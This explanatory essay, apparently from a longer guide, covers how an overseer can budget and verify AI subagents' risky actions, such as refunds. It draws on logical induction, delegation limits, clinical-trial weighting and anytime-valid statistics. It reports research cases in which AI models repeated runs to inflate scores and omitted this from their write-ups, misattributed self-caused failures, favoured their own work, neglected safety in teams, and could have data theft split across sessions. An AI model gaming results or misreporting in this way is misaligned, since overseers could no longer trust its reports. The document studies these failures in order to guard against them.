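Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an auction to decide whose advice to follow. Their agent faces one decision after another and has a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. An overseer could treat each subagent as a hypothesis that offers to do a task and promises a certain result. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero, and each round works like this:

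1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.
2. It bids the promised reward or all its wealth, whichever is smaller.
3. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
5. Every hypothesis, whether it won or not, receives a small allowance.

Suppose hypothesis A promises 0.9 but has a wealth of only 0.3, while hypothesis B promises 0.6 and has a wealth of 2. A can bid only 0.3, so B wins with a bid of 0.6. If the reward is 0.5, B's wealth falls to 1.9 before the allowance is added. A hypothesis that keeps promising too much eventually has too little wealth to win.

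The accounts also limit how much all the hypotheses together can overpromise. Money enters them only as rewards and allowances and leaves only as winning bids. Since nobody can bid more than it has, no account falls below zero. So over any number of rounds:

**total winning bids − total rewards ≤ total allowances**

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. The first hypothesis receives 1 in the first round and 1/2 in the second, and the second hypothesis receives a quarter of those amounts. The sum of 1/i² over infinitely many hypotheses is about 1.645, and the sum of 1/n over 1,000 rounds is about 7.485. The total allowance is the product of these sums, so over 1,000 rounds the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most about 12.3 units, or 0.012 per round. After a million rounds, the limit is only about 24.

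A subagent can overpromise without losing money. If it promises 0.9 and earns 0.6, it has overpromised, but the staff might have earned only 0.5. An overseer could make the limit on overpromising also limit losses by adding a reserve price to the auction. If the staff reliably earn 0.5 per task, a subagent would have to bid at least 0.5 to get one, and otherwise the staff would do it. Every winning bid would then be at least what the staff would have earned, so the total shortfall relative to the staff's earnings could never exceed the total allowances, even if all the subagents failed together.

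The allowances also give unlucky hypotheses another chance. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that keeps promising more than the agent expects will win again and again. Oesterheld and colleagues use this, along with the limit on overpromising, to prove that the agent's average reward eventually at least matches any payoff that a sufficiently simple hypothesis can guarantee.

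But "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose the first hypothesis wins the opening round and always promises and earns 0.6, while the tenth would earn 0.9 if anyone tried it. The tenth receives only 1/(100n) in round n, so it would need more than 10²⁵ rounds to save the 0.6 required to compete. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents behave reasonably only in the limit. An overseer with five subagents could instead give each the same larger allowance at the start, and the overseer would risk no more than the sum of those allowances.

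The auction needs further changes for real work. In the theory, rewards can't fall below zero, but a wrong refund loses $200, so a subagent's account would have to cover its bid plus the largest possible loss. If results are late, that money has to stay reserved until they are final. The theory also counts only the reward from the current decision, so a hypothesis could deliver the reward it promised and still cause lasting damage. The design draws on logical induction, in which traders with limited budgets bet on mathematical claims.

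### Subagents that delegate further

A subagent may delegate to subagents of its own. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system in which limits can only shrink as work passes down the chain. At each step, trusted software outside the AI models computes what the next agent may access and how much harm it may risk. By default, each agent's harm limit is 70% of the previous agent's. Applied to a $10,000 loss budget, this rule would give the next three agents in the chain limits of $7,000, $4,900 and $3,430.

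Each new agent also inherits the amount already used. If the first agent has used $2,000, the next agent, with a limit of $7,000, has $5,000 left. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can affect never grows from one step to the next, so an attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain can affect only the resources that agent could.

The theorem compares agents along one chain and doesn't limit the total for agents working side by side. If the agent with $7,000 hired three others at $4,900 each, they could lose $14,700 between them. The additive rule therefore has to hold for every agent that delegates:

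**the agent's own losses + the budgets it gives to others ≤ its own budget**

The agent with $7,000 could keep $1,000 for its own work and give three others $2,000 each. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if every agent follows this rule, total resource use never exceeds the top-level budget, however many levels there are.

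Software can enforce this. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for AI agents, subtracts a new agent's allowance from the budget of the agent that hires it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by giving one to a new agent.

Adding up worst cases also assumes that one agent's actions don't make another's more harmful. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send anything out, and another can email outsiders but has nothing confidential to send. Each may seem harmless, but together they can leak the records, which is much more harmful than the sum of what each could do alone.

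Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations and checks each action against everything done earlier in the session. In a test, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. An attacker can also get around the check by reading data in one session and sending it in another. An overseer should therefore set budgets based on what the subagents can do together.

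### How working in a team changes behaviour

Splitting up work can also make subagents less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between safety and savings.

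The teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most 5 points for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models.

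Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test the whole system or notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team across all five models, and how much of it those differences in testing, noticing and fixing can account for:

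| Change | More sepsis cases caught | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Safety document from the manager | 15 points | 6% |
| One agent as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 points | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 84% |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system.

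Srinivasan and colleagues assigned these changes at random, so their experiment shows that the changes affected safety. Why they did so is less certain, because the researchers observed the agents' testing and fixing but did not control it. On the news task, testing and fixing accounted for 16% of the difference between teams and single agents, and that figure was not statistically significant. The experiment also used only versions of Claude.

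Separate loss budgets could encourage the same narrow focus. If the purchasing agent notices that a batch of jackets is faulty, it may not act, because the refunds will appear in another agent's account. The company could make one agent or employee responsible for the total loss, with authority to pause any subagent. It should also test the team as a whole, because a subagent that performs well alone may not do so in a team. The results for Mythos Preview show that a small gap on one task doesn't rule out a large one on another.

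## When does a partial result count as settled?

Every rule for limiting or dividing a loss budget depends on knowing which results are settled. If the shop treats a refund as settled too early, it frees $200 of the budget while it can still lose that money, but if it waits too long, a good agent sits idle. The clearest formal answer comes from mathematics, where a proof settles a question permanently.

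*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Simulated traders buy and sell these shares while a separate process keeps proving theorems. A subroutine called the Budgeter limits what each trader can lose.

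### The Budgeter

A world, in this setting, is one way of marking every claim as true or false. It remains possible until it contradicts something that the theorem-proving process has proved. Before each trade, the Budgeter works out two amounts for every possible world:

- M is the money the trader has left in that world, which is its starting budget b plus its gains and minus its losses on all earlier trades.
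- L is the amount that the new trade would lose in that world.

It then sets the size of the trade:

**trade allowed = planned trade × the smallest value, over all possible worlds, of 1 / max(1, L/M)**

If the trader can afford the loss in every possible world, the factor is 1 and the trade goes ahead in full. If the trade would lose $6 in some world where the trader has only $2 left, the factor is one third. The Budgeter also blocks all of a trader's later trades once the trader's planned trades would have lost b or more in any world that was possible at the time.

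Suppose a trader has a budget of $10:

| Day | Proved so far | Least money left before trading | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $10 | buys 16 shares in claim A at 50 cents, for $8 |
| 2 | nothing | $2 (if A is false) | none |
| 3 | A is true | $18 | buys 12 shares in claim B at 50 cents, for $6 |

On day 2, the trader has $18 in the worlds where A is true and $2 in the worlds where A is false. The proof on day 3 rules out those worlds, which frees the $8 the trader had at risk and its $8 profit, so it can buy the shares in B. If it had tried to buy them on day 2, the Budgeter would have cut the purchase to a third and then stopped the trader permanently, even though A turned out to be true. If the process had disproved A instead, the trader would have continued with $2.

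The price of A does not affect this. It might rise to 95 cents on day 2 because other traders think A is almost certainly true, and the trader would still have only $2 to use. A release requires the bad world to be impossible, and a favourable estimate only shows that it is less likely. The trader can benefit from the high price only by selling. If it sold its 16 shares for $15.20, it would have $17.20 in every world, because someone else would hold the risk. A company could likewise pay an insurer to take over the risk of its open refunds.

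Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a trader never loses more than b in any world that is still possible. The list of proved claims only grows, so any world that is possible today was also possible on every earlier day. A trader that is still active has therefore stayed within its budget in that world so far, and the Budgeter has never had to shrink one of its trades. So M equals the money the trader has left in that world, and the formula prevents the next trade from losing more than M.

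Calculating losses world by world can also be less wasteful than adding up worst cases. Suppose two people each claim the $200 refund for the same jacket, only one of them is entitled to it, and the agent pays both. The refund account would charge $400, but the shop loses $200 whichever claim is false.

The construction runs a copy of every trader at every whole-dollar budget and never raises a copy's budget. It scales the copies down so steeply that infinitely many of them together can lose at most $2. If a trader needs to be $50 down before its strategy pays off, the construction stops its $10 copy but lets its $51 copy continue. Proofs free up money only within each copy's budget.

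### What changes outside mathematics

The refund company can gather evidence against particular ways a refund might be wrong, but it can't prove that the refund was correct. A parcel scan at the warehouse shows that the customer sent something back, and opening the parcel shows whether it contains the jacket. Neither shows that the customer hasn't also asked the bank to reverse the original payment. To apply the Budgeter's test, the company would need to list every way to lose the $200 and have a reason to rule out each one, and it can never be certain that the list is complete.

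Unlike a proof, a settled refund can also reopen. Suppose the company releases 50 old refunds and the agent pays 50 new ones. Five of the old ones then turn out to be wrong. Realised losses are now $1,000 and exposure is still $10,000, so the company has gone over its budget without breaking any rule. It can block new refunds until the total falls, but it can't undo the release. If this happens regularly, the company needs to keep part of its budget permanently unused.

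Waiting for certainty isn't practical either. In the market, a claim that nobody ever proves or disproves ties up the trader's money forever, unless the trader sells. A company that waited for proof would soon have all its money tied up in refunds that were almost certainly fine, so it has to accept a weaker test and work out how much it could still lose.

### Practical substitutes for proof

| Substitute | When the company frees the $200 | Loss that can remain |
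|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | when the period ends | mistakes that surface later or never |
| Independent check | when the refund passes | mistakes that the checker misses |
| Reversal | when the reversal is final | its cost, and any side effects |
| Deposit | at once, for the amount the deposit covers | losses above the deposit |

A waiting period works best when the loss would come from someone making a claim. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer has 60 days to appeal. If that deadline is legally binding and the customer doesn't appeal, the company owes nothing on day 61, which is close to proof that the refusal won't lead to a loss. When the agent wrongly pays a refund, the money is already gone, so 60 days without a reported problem means only that nobody has found a mistake.

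The company can estimate how much this matters. The accounting rule keeps the losses it discovers in time within $10,000. If every wrong refund has at least a given chance of discovery before its release, then

**expected total loss ≤ loss budget ÷ chance of discovery in time**

If the chance is 95%, the limit on the expected loss is about $10,500; if it is 50%, the limit is $20,000. This guarantee is also weaker than the previous one because it limits the average loss, not the loss in every outcome.

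Independent checks can be much faster. If staff compare each refund with the order and the returned parcel on day 5, the same budget supports 600 refunds in 60 days instead of 50. If they miss one wrong refund in ten, the company can keep its expected loss within $10,000 by lowering the budget in its books to $9,000. But this assumes that they are equally likely to catch any mistake. If the agent keeps making one kind of mistake that they never notice, the chance of discovering those mistakes is zero and the formula puts no limit on the expected loss.

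Checking a random sample takes less time than checking every refund, but it settles only the refunds in the sample. If staff check ten of 50 open refunds and find all ten correct, the company can release $2,000. The result is also some evidence that the other 40 are correct, and the company may use it when judging the agent, but each of those 40 could still cost $200.

Reversing an action removes the loss itself, if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the payment processor holds each refund for 24 hours, during which the company can cancel it at the cost of a $5 voucher for the annoyed customer. Once the company has cancelled a refund, it can release $195. It can't release anything just because it is still able to cancel, since most wrong refunds are discovered weeks after the 24 hours have passed. Other work may also depend on the refund by the time it is cancelled. If the purchasing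 agent has already changed its next order because the books showed a jacket coming back, cancelling the refund doesn't correct the order.

A deposit leaves the result open but makes someone else pay if it goes wrong. If the agent's vendor deposits $2,000 with the company, the agent can have 60 refunds open instead of 50, because the vendor would cover the first ten losses. The company has to keep the deposit until the last of those refunds settles. Building clients do something similar when they hold back part of the price until the period for reporting defects ends.

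The company could instead hold back the refund itself, for example by paying it as store credit that the customer can't use for 60 days. That would remove nearly all the risk, since the company could cancel the credit if it found a mistake. But every honest customer would then wait two months for their money.

### Learning from unfinished results

The company can learn something about the agent from an open refund long before it is safe to release the $200. Ignoring open refunds can be misleading, because a wrong refund settles as soon as someone discovers it, while a correct one usually takes the full 60 days. If the agent pays 50 refunds and one is found to be wrong on day 30, that is the only settled refund, so the agent's error rate on settled refunds is 100%. The company can avoid this distortion by waiting until the whole batch is 60 days old, or by using a method that accounts for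 open refunds.

The simplest bandit algorithms for delayed feedback choose using the results that have arrived and add the others later. If the options don't change, the losses from the delay come from the choices the algorithms make before bad results arrive. A cap on exposure limits these losses too, because the agent has to stop once its open refunds fill the budget.

#### Early signals

Algorithms for intermediate feedback use an early sign of how a result will turn out. Suppose the warehouse scans a returned parcel within ten days for 80% of the refunds that staff approve. In company records, 0.5% of refunds with a scan are wrong, compared with 8% of those without one, which gives 2% overall. If only 40% of the agent's refunds have a scan by day 10, its predicted error rate is 5%, above its break-even point of about 4.8%. The company can make this prediction 50 days before the refunds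 settle.

The prediction assumes that a scanned refund is as likely to be correct when the agent issues it as it was when staff did. If fraudsters discover that the agent pays anyone who returns a parcel, they can send empty boxes. The share of refunds with a scan would stay high while the error rate rose. The company therefore has to keep comparing the early signal with final results, and start again when it changes the agent. Until someone opens the box, the company could still lose up to $200 on a scanned refund.

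#### Counting part of the waiting time

Doctors face a similar delay when they look for a safe dose of a new treatment. They give successive patients higher or lower doses depending on how many earlier patients had serious side effects, but side effects from radiotherapy can appear six months or more later. The continual reassessment method, a statistical way of choosing the next dose, originally required doctors to follow every current patient for the whole observation period before choosing. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities* credits Cheung and Chappell with the version, published in 2000, that uses data from patients still under observation.

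In their time-to-event version, a patient without side effects so far counts in proportion to the share of the observation period completed. A patient who has had serious side effects counts in full. van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, give the usual weight as

**weight = time observed so far ÷ length of the observation period**

A refund that has caused no problem by day 30 of 60 has a weight of one half. If p is the agent's error rate, and wrong refunds come to light evenly over the 60 days, the chance that a refund shows no problem by day 30 is 1 − p/2.

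Suppose the agent paid 50 refunds 30 days ago, and one has proved wrong. Without the trial method's prior assumptions and its model of how risk rises with dose, the estimated error rate is the p that makes this record most likely. That p maximises p × (1 − p/2)⁴⁹, and it is 4%. Counting the 49 refunds with no error found so far as correct would give only 2%. The company can see halfway through the follow-up period that the agent is close to its break-even point.

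The weights are too generous if harm tends to appear late. Perhaps most wrong refunds come to light only when customers' bank disputes arrive in the second month, and just a quarter appear by day 30. The correct weight at day 30 is then one quarter, and the same record gives an estimate of 8%:

| Share of mistakes that surface by day 30 | Estimated error rate | Mistakes to expect among the 50 by day 60 |
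|---|---|---|
| all | 2% | 1 |
| half | 4% | 2 |
| a quarter | 8% | 4 |

An agent with a 4% error rate is worth keeping, while one with an 8% error rate loses money per case on average. Telling them apart depends on knowing how long mistakes take to surface, which a new agent's record can't yet show. The staff's past mistakes give a first estimate of that delay, but the agent may make different mistakes.

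van Werkhoven and colleagues consider the simple weights reasonable if the risk is roughly constant over the period or if little is known about its timing. Some trials use other weights. A lung cancer trial that they describe watched patients for a year and gave half of the weight to the first three months, because its doctors expected about as many early side effects as late ones. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial that gives 60% of the weight after 8 weeks and 80% after 12, although full observation lasts 52 weeks. The simple formula would give about 15% and 23%. Such high early weights are right only if most of the harm appears early, and this trial expected its treatment to cause late side effects.

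These choices are often impossible to check afterwards. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reviewed 61 trials that used the method. More than half assumed side effects were equally likely at any time, and 35 didn't report when they occurred. Even with dates, most trials had too few side effects to test the assumption. An overseer can avoid the problem of missing dates by recording when each mistake was discovered, as well as the loss it caused.

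The method does have advantages over waiting. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a comparison in which it identified the highest tolerable dose more accurately than a simpler rule-based design, without making patients more likely to receive toxic doses. The trials don't rely on the weights alone. One follows its first three patients for the full period before allowing any higher dose, and the lung cancer trial required at least three patients with three months of follow-up each.

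That trial gave good results less weight than bad ones when treatment was incomplete. Patients who received less than 80% of the planned drug and had no serious side effects counted only up to their last day at the full dose. Those who had serious side effects counted in full. An overseer could do the same with refunds that staff corrected before payment. These refunds are weak evidence in the agent's favour, but any mistake the staff had to correct still counts against it.

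#### Deciding without waiting for every result

van Werkhoven and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no weights. Before pausing a trial, the doctors can work out the next dose twice, first assuming that every unfinished patient will have serious side effects and then assuming that none will. If both calculations give the same dose, waiting can't change the decision.

The refund company could apply this to the trial of 98 refunds that allows one mistake. If two refunds have proved wrong, the agent has failed whatever happens to the rest, so the company can stop at once. If 97 have settled without a mistake, the agent passes even if the last one is wrong. If 49 have settled without a mistake and 49 are open, the company has to wait. Like the Budgeter, this check covers every outcome that is still possible. A decision about the agent can be final while some of its refunds are still open,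 but those refunds stay on the account.

#### Why the weights can't release budget

Each open refund should count toward exposure at its full $200, because using the same weights here would understate the possible loss. If a quiet refund were charged at only $100 on day 30, an agent with 50 refunds open at that age would have $5,000 freed and could pay 25 more. If all 75 were wrong, the company would lose $15,000. If refunds went out at a steady rate and each charge fell evenly to zero over 60 days, the account would show $10,000 while 100 refunds were open, and the company could lose $20,000 on them.

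A weight measures how much evidence a month without reported mistakes provides about the agent's error rate, but it doesn't reduce the loss if a refund turns out to be wrong. A company that uses statistical accounting could lower the charge as refunds age, but only after estimating how many mistakes are discovered late and how likely they are to occur together.

### Who can declare a result settled?

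If a subagent's own assessment of a refund could free budget, the limit would depend on the subagent's reliability, which the overseer doesn't yet know. The subagent is easy to ask and has the most detailed information about its work, but if it wrongly accepted a customer's story, it will also report that the refund was correct.

Recent tests show that AI agents' reports can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better training method. When they made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. The researchers had to check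 every result themselves.

A report can be false without any intent to mislead. In another Epoch AI test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented these failures as an important finding about the models, but its own setup had caused them.

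Asking a model to compare its work with someone else's doesn't solve the problem, because models can favour their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it. If the refund agent had to judge whether its own decision or a staff member's was right, a similar preference would lead it to count some of its mistakes as successes. Each of those errors would free up $200 of the agent's limit, even though the company had already lost that money.

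A second copy of the same model is therefore a poor checker, because it may share the first copy's preference or fall for the same trick.

The checker can also be an AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of academic articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Reviewing an article is a different task from finding out whether a customer returned a jacket, but the result suggests that an overseer shouldn't reject a checker merely because it is an AI. The refund company can test a candidate by mixing refunds it knows are wrong into the ones it sends for checking and counting how many the checker catches. The company can then estimate the chance of discovery, at least for the kinds of mistake it included.

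The checker also needs evidence that the subagent can't alter. If the refund agent writes the case notes and the checker reads only those notes, the check adds little, however capable the checker is. A warehouse scan or bank record that the agent can't edit is better evidence. The company should also choose which refunds to check, because an agent that made that choice could leave out the doubtful ones, much as Sol left out its repeated runs.

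The company can still act on the agent's reports of its own mistakes. If the agent reports that it paid a refund by mistake, the company can move the $200 from exposure to realised losses immediately. That frees no budget, so a false report could make the company stop a good agent too early but couldn't increase the amount the company can lose. If the agent reports that a refund was correct, the $200 still counts as exposure until someone else confirms the report or the 60 days have passed.

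## How much settled evidence justifies a larger budget?

To justify a larger budget, the company needs evidence that the agent will rarely be wrong on future refunds. The number of results it needs depends on the error rate it wants to rule out.

Suppose the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, each independently of the others. The chance of n correct refunds in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect record, the company can rule out any error rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

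**highest error rate not ruled out ≈ 3 ÷ number of results, if all are correct**

By the statistical rule of three, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 300 correct results (exactly 299). Ruling out 0.1% takes about 2,995, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates for tests of harmful output. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would get a perfect score on a 313-prompt benchmark 73% of the time.

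People commonly require much less evidence. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites advice to build test suites of 10 to 50 cases. Taneja and Weber (2026) write in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that a rule of "ten clean approvals" can't exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. They work for a company that makes controls for agents, but the arithmetic is easy to check: an agent with that failure rate would have a 0.741 to the tenth power, or 5%, chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

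A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed. To show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the same method requires 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three.

### How long 300 results take

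The loss budget limits how fast the company can collect these results:

**days needed = results × days to settle × stake ÷ loss budget**

For the refund agent, this is 300 × 60 × $200 ÷ $10,000, or 360 days. Faster settlement and smaller stakes both help:

| Refund size | Settled after | Open at once | Days for 300 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 60 days | 50 | 360 |
| $200 | 5 days, by a staff check | 50 | 30 |
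| $50 | 60 days | 200 | 90 |
| $50 | 5 days, by a staff check | 200 | 7.5 |

The faster results support weaker conclusions. If staff miss one mistake in ten, 300 passed checks rule out error rates above about 1.1%, rather than above 1%. Results on $50 refunds may not apply to $200 refunds, which attract more fraud. And 300 refunds from a single week show only how the agent handles that week's customers, without the Christmas returns that a year's worth would include.

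### What the evidence buys

For a raise from $10,000 to $20,000 under worst-case accounting, the agent only needs an error rate below its break-even point of about 4.8%, and the company has to be able to bear the larger loss. The tighter bound of 1% matters if the company wants to stop charging every open refund at $200.

Suppose the error rate is at most 1%, mistakes are independent, and 1,000 refunds are open. The company should expect at most ten mistakes, or $2,000 in losses. The chance of more than 20 mistakes is about 0.15%, and the chance of more than 21 is about 0.07%, so $4,200 is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding. If every refund were wrong, the company would lose $200,000. By the same 0.1% standard, a $10,000 budget would cover about 3,100 open refunds, compared with 50 if it had to cover the worst case.

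The 1% is uncertain because a worse agent could pass the 300-refund trial by luck. An agent with a 2% error rate has a 0.2% chance of getting all 300 right, and if it does, it has about a 35% chance of losing more than $4,200 on the next 1,000 refunds. But whatever the agent's true error rate, the chance that it both passes the trial and then loses more than $4,200 is below 0.1%.

Statistical accounting adds three requirements to those of worst-case accounting:

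- The error rate was as low as the company believes.
- It stays that low for the refunds that are now open.
- Mistakes are independent.

Even if all of these hold, the company can no longer be certain of staying within its budget. With a new batch of 1,000 every 60 days, a 0.1% risk of going over in each batch adds up to nearly 6% over ten years. The company also no longer has any limit below $200,000 on the size of the excess. The change therefore raises the limit on losses, even if the budget is still recorded as $10,000.

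Independence is the weakest of the three. Suppose that in one 60-day period out of 200, a trick spreads among customers and makes half of the refunds wrong. That adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the average error rate, but it gives each batch a 0.5% chance of losing $100,000. There would be a 97% chance that no such event happened in the six periods when the company collected its 300 results.

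A longer perfect record doesn't necessarily justify a larger budget. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if test results may be linked, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence, unless the assessor thinks the software might have no faults. A very long run of successes may occur because the tests keep repeating each other. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) also warns that certificates of agent risk depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

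If the company could survive losing $50,000, it can cap the worst case at that amount, which allows 250 open refunds, and use the statistical estimate to decide how much cash to keep ready. If the losses then turned out not to be independent, they could be large, but the company would survive them.

### Why checking often makes errors more likely

The 5% error limit applies to a single check, made at a time fixed in advance. A company that wants to expand will be tempted to check the record every week and raise the budget as soon as the record looks good enough.

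The three trials described earlier allow no mistakes in 62 refunds, one mistake in 98, or two in 131. An agent exactly at the break-even point has about a 5% chance of passing each one. If the company checks at all three points and raises the budget at the first pass, the agent's chance of getting the larger budget rises to about 9%. If the company keeps checking forever, the agent is certain to pass eventually, because the company keeps counting until a lucky stretch and then stops.

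Scientists make the same mistake. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. One remedy is to choose the number of refunds in advance and check the results only once, but then the company can't act early on an excellent record or extend a trial that falls just short.

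### Betting that the agent is safe

Ramdas and colleagues describe methods that remain valid however often someone checks the data. For example, a bettor could start with $1 and bet against the claim that the agent is unsafe. "Unsafe" means that every refund has at least a 1 in 21 chance of being wrong (about 4.8%, the break-even point), whatever happened before it. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair to the bettor, so large winnings are evidence against it.

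Suppose the bettor believes the error rate is 2%. After each refund, the bettor's money is multiplied by the probability of the result at 2%, divided by its probability at one in 21:

- **correct refund:** 0.98 ÷ (20/21) = 1.029
- **wrong refund:** 0.02 ÷ (1/21) = 0.42

If the true rate is one in 21, these factors average exactly 1, and if it is higher, they average less. The account might develop like this:

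| Refunds settled | Wrong so far | Bettor's money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 50 | 0 | $4.18 |
| 100 | 1 | $7.12 |
| 137 | 1 | $20.50 |

The company raises the budget once the bettor has $20. If the agent is unsafe, the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A higher chance would let the bettor stop at $20 and expect to leave with more than the original $1, which is impossible in a game with no advantage. This is called Ville's inequality. The bettor's money at any moment is called an e-value, and the running total is an e-process.

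Because the results can be checked at any time, an agent that makes no mistakes needs 105 refunds to pass with these bets, compared with 62 in the fixed trial. A bettor who stakes everything on a perfect record multiplies the money by 1.05 each time and reaches $20 after 62 refunds, but a single mistake leaves nothing. An agent with a true error rate of 2% needs about 280 refunds on average, which takes about 11 months with 50 open at a time.

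A confidence sequence uses the same idea to estimate the error rate. A separate bettor tests each possible rate, and the company keeps every rate whose bettor has less than $20. With a probability of at least 95%, the resulting range contains the true rate at every moment. If the bettors spread their money evenly over all alternatives, 300 correct refunds rule out rates above 2.9%, and about 980 are needed to rule out rates above 1%. Under the rule of three, 300 are enough to rule out rates above 1%.

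The company should enter refund results in the order the agent made the payments, because correct and wrong refunds settle at different speeds. The bettor's winnings show only that the agent wasn't unsafe throughout the record, and an agent that becomes worse after refund 137 will already have passed.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies e-processes to language models that keep learning while in use. In its example, a hospital allows at most 5% of a model's released answers to fail a rule-based check. The model gives each answer a confidence score, and the system must choose a cut-off score for release. For each cut-off, a bettor bets against the claim that releasing answers at that cut-off is unsafe. The system uses the lowest cut-off whose bettor has won enough, and releases nothing if no bettor has.

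The check runs on every answer, including those the hospital withholds, so the system can gather evidence before it takes any risk. This works wherever a fast and reliable check exists. Of the ten methods that Khosravi and Huo compared, only theirs kept its guarantee and still released answers in every test. The guarantee allows a margin above 5% that shrinks as the system releases more answers, and it covers only mistakes that the check can detect. The refund company has no such check, because it can't find out whether a refund it never paid would have led to a bank dispute two months later.

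Limiting the number of checks matters more when a person has to do them. *CELEUS* (2026) reaches a chosen precision with fewer human judgements by combining e-processes with an approximate score that is easy to obtain.

### Choosing among many candidates

Even a valid test lets some poor agents pass. Suppose the company tries 100 agents in the trial of 98 refunds. Ten are good and get 2% of refunds wrong, and the other 90 only break even. About four of the good agents pass. So do four or five of the others, because each has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. About half of the agents that get a larger budget therefore only break even.

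Alpha-investing, introduced in Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing*, gives the overseer a budget for false approvals. It limits the ratio of expected false passes to expected total passes. The overseer starts with some "alpha-wealth", say 5%, and risks part of it on each test. In a test at level α, an unsafe agent has at most a chance α of passing. If the agent fails, the overseer subtracts α ÷ (1 − α) from the alpha-wealth. If the agent passes, the overseer adds to it, in this example by up to 5 percentage points.

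With tests at the 1% level, four failures in a row reduce the wealth from 5% to just under 1%, so the company would have to make the fifth test stricter. It therefore makes sense to test the most promising candidates first. Stricter tests also take longer. At the 1% level, an agent needs 95 correct refunds in a row instead of 62.

The original method finishes one test before starting the next. With a 60-day wait, the company would rather run many trials at once. *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan, 2018) shows that it can't ignore the unfinished ones. If it did, and started 100 trials on the same day, each could use the same wealth because none would have a result yet. In the paper's simulations, a method that ignored unfinished tests kept the share of false discoveries to its 5% target only when at least 40% of the tested effects were real.

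Their solution is to assume that every unfinished test will bring no reward. One version follows this rule:

**sum of the levels of all tests started ÷ number of finished passes (at least 1) ≤ 5%**

Suppose the company starts ten trials at the 0.5% level. Their levels sum to 5%, so it can't start another. The first pass changes nothing, because the rule already divides by one before any trial passes. After a second pass, the sum may rise to 10%, which allows ten more trials. The accounting rule treats open refunds similarly.

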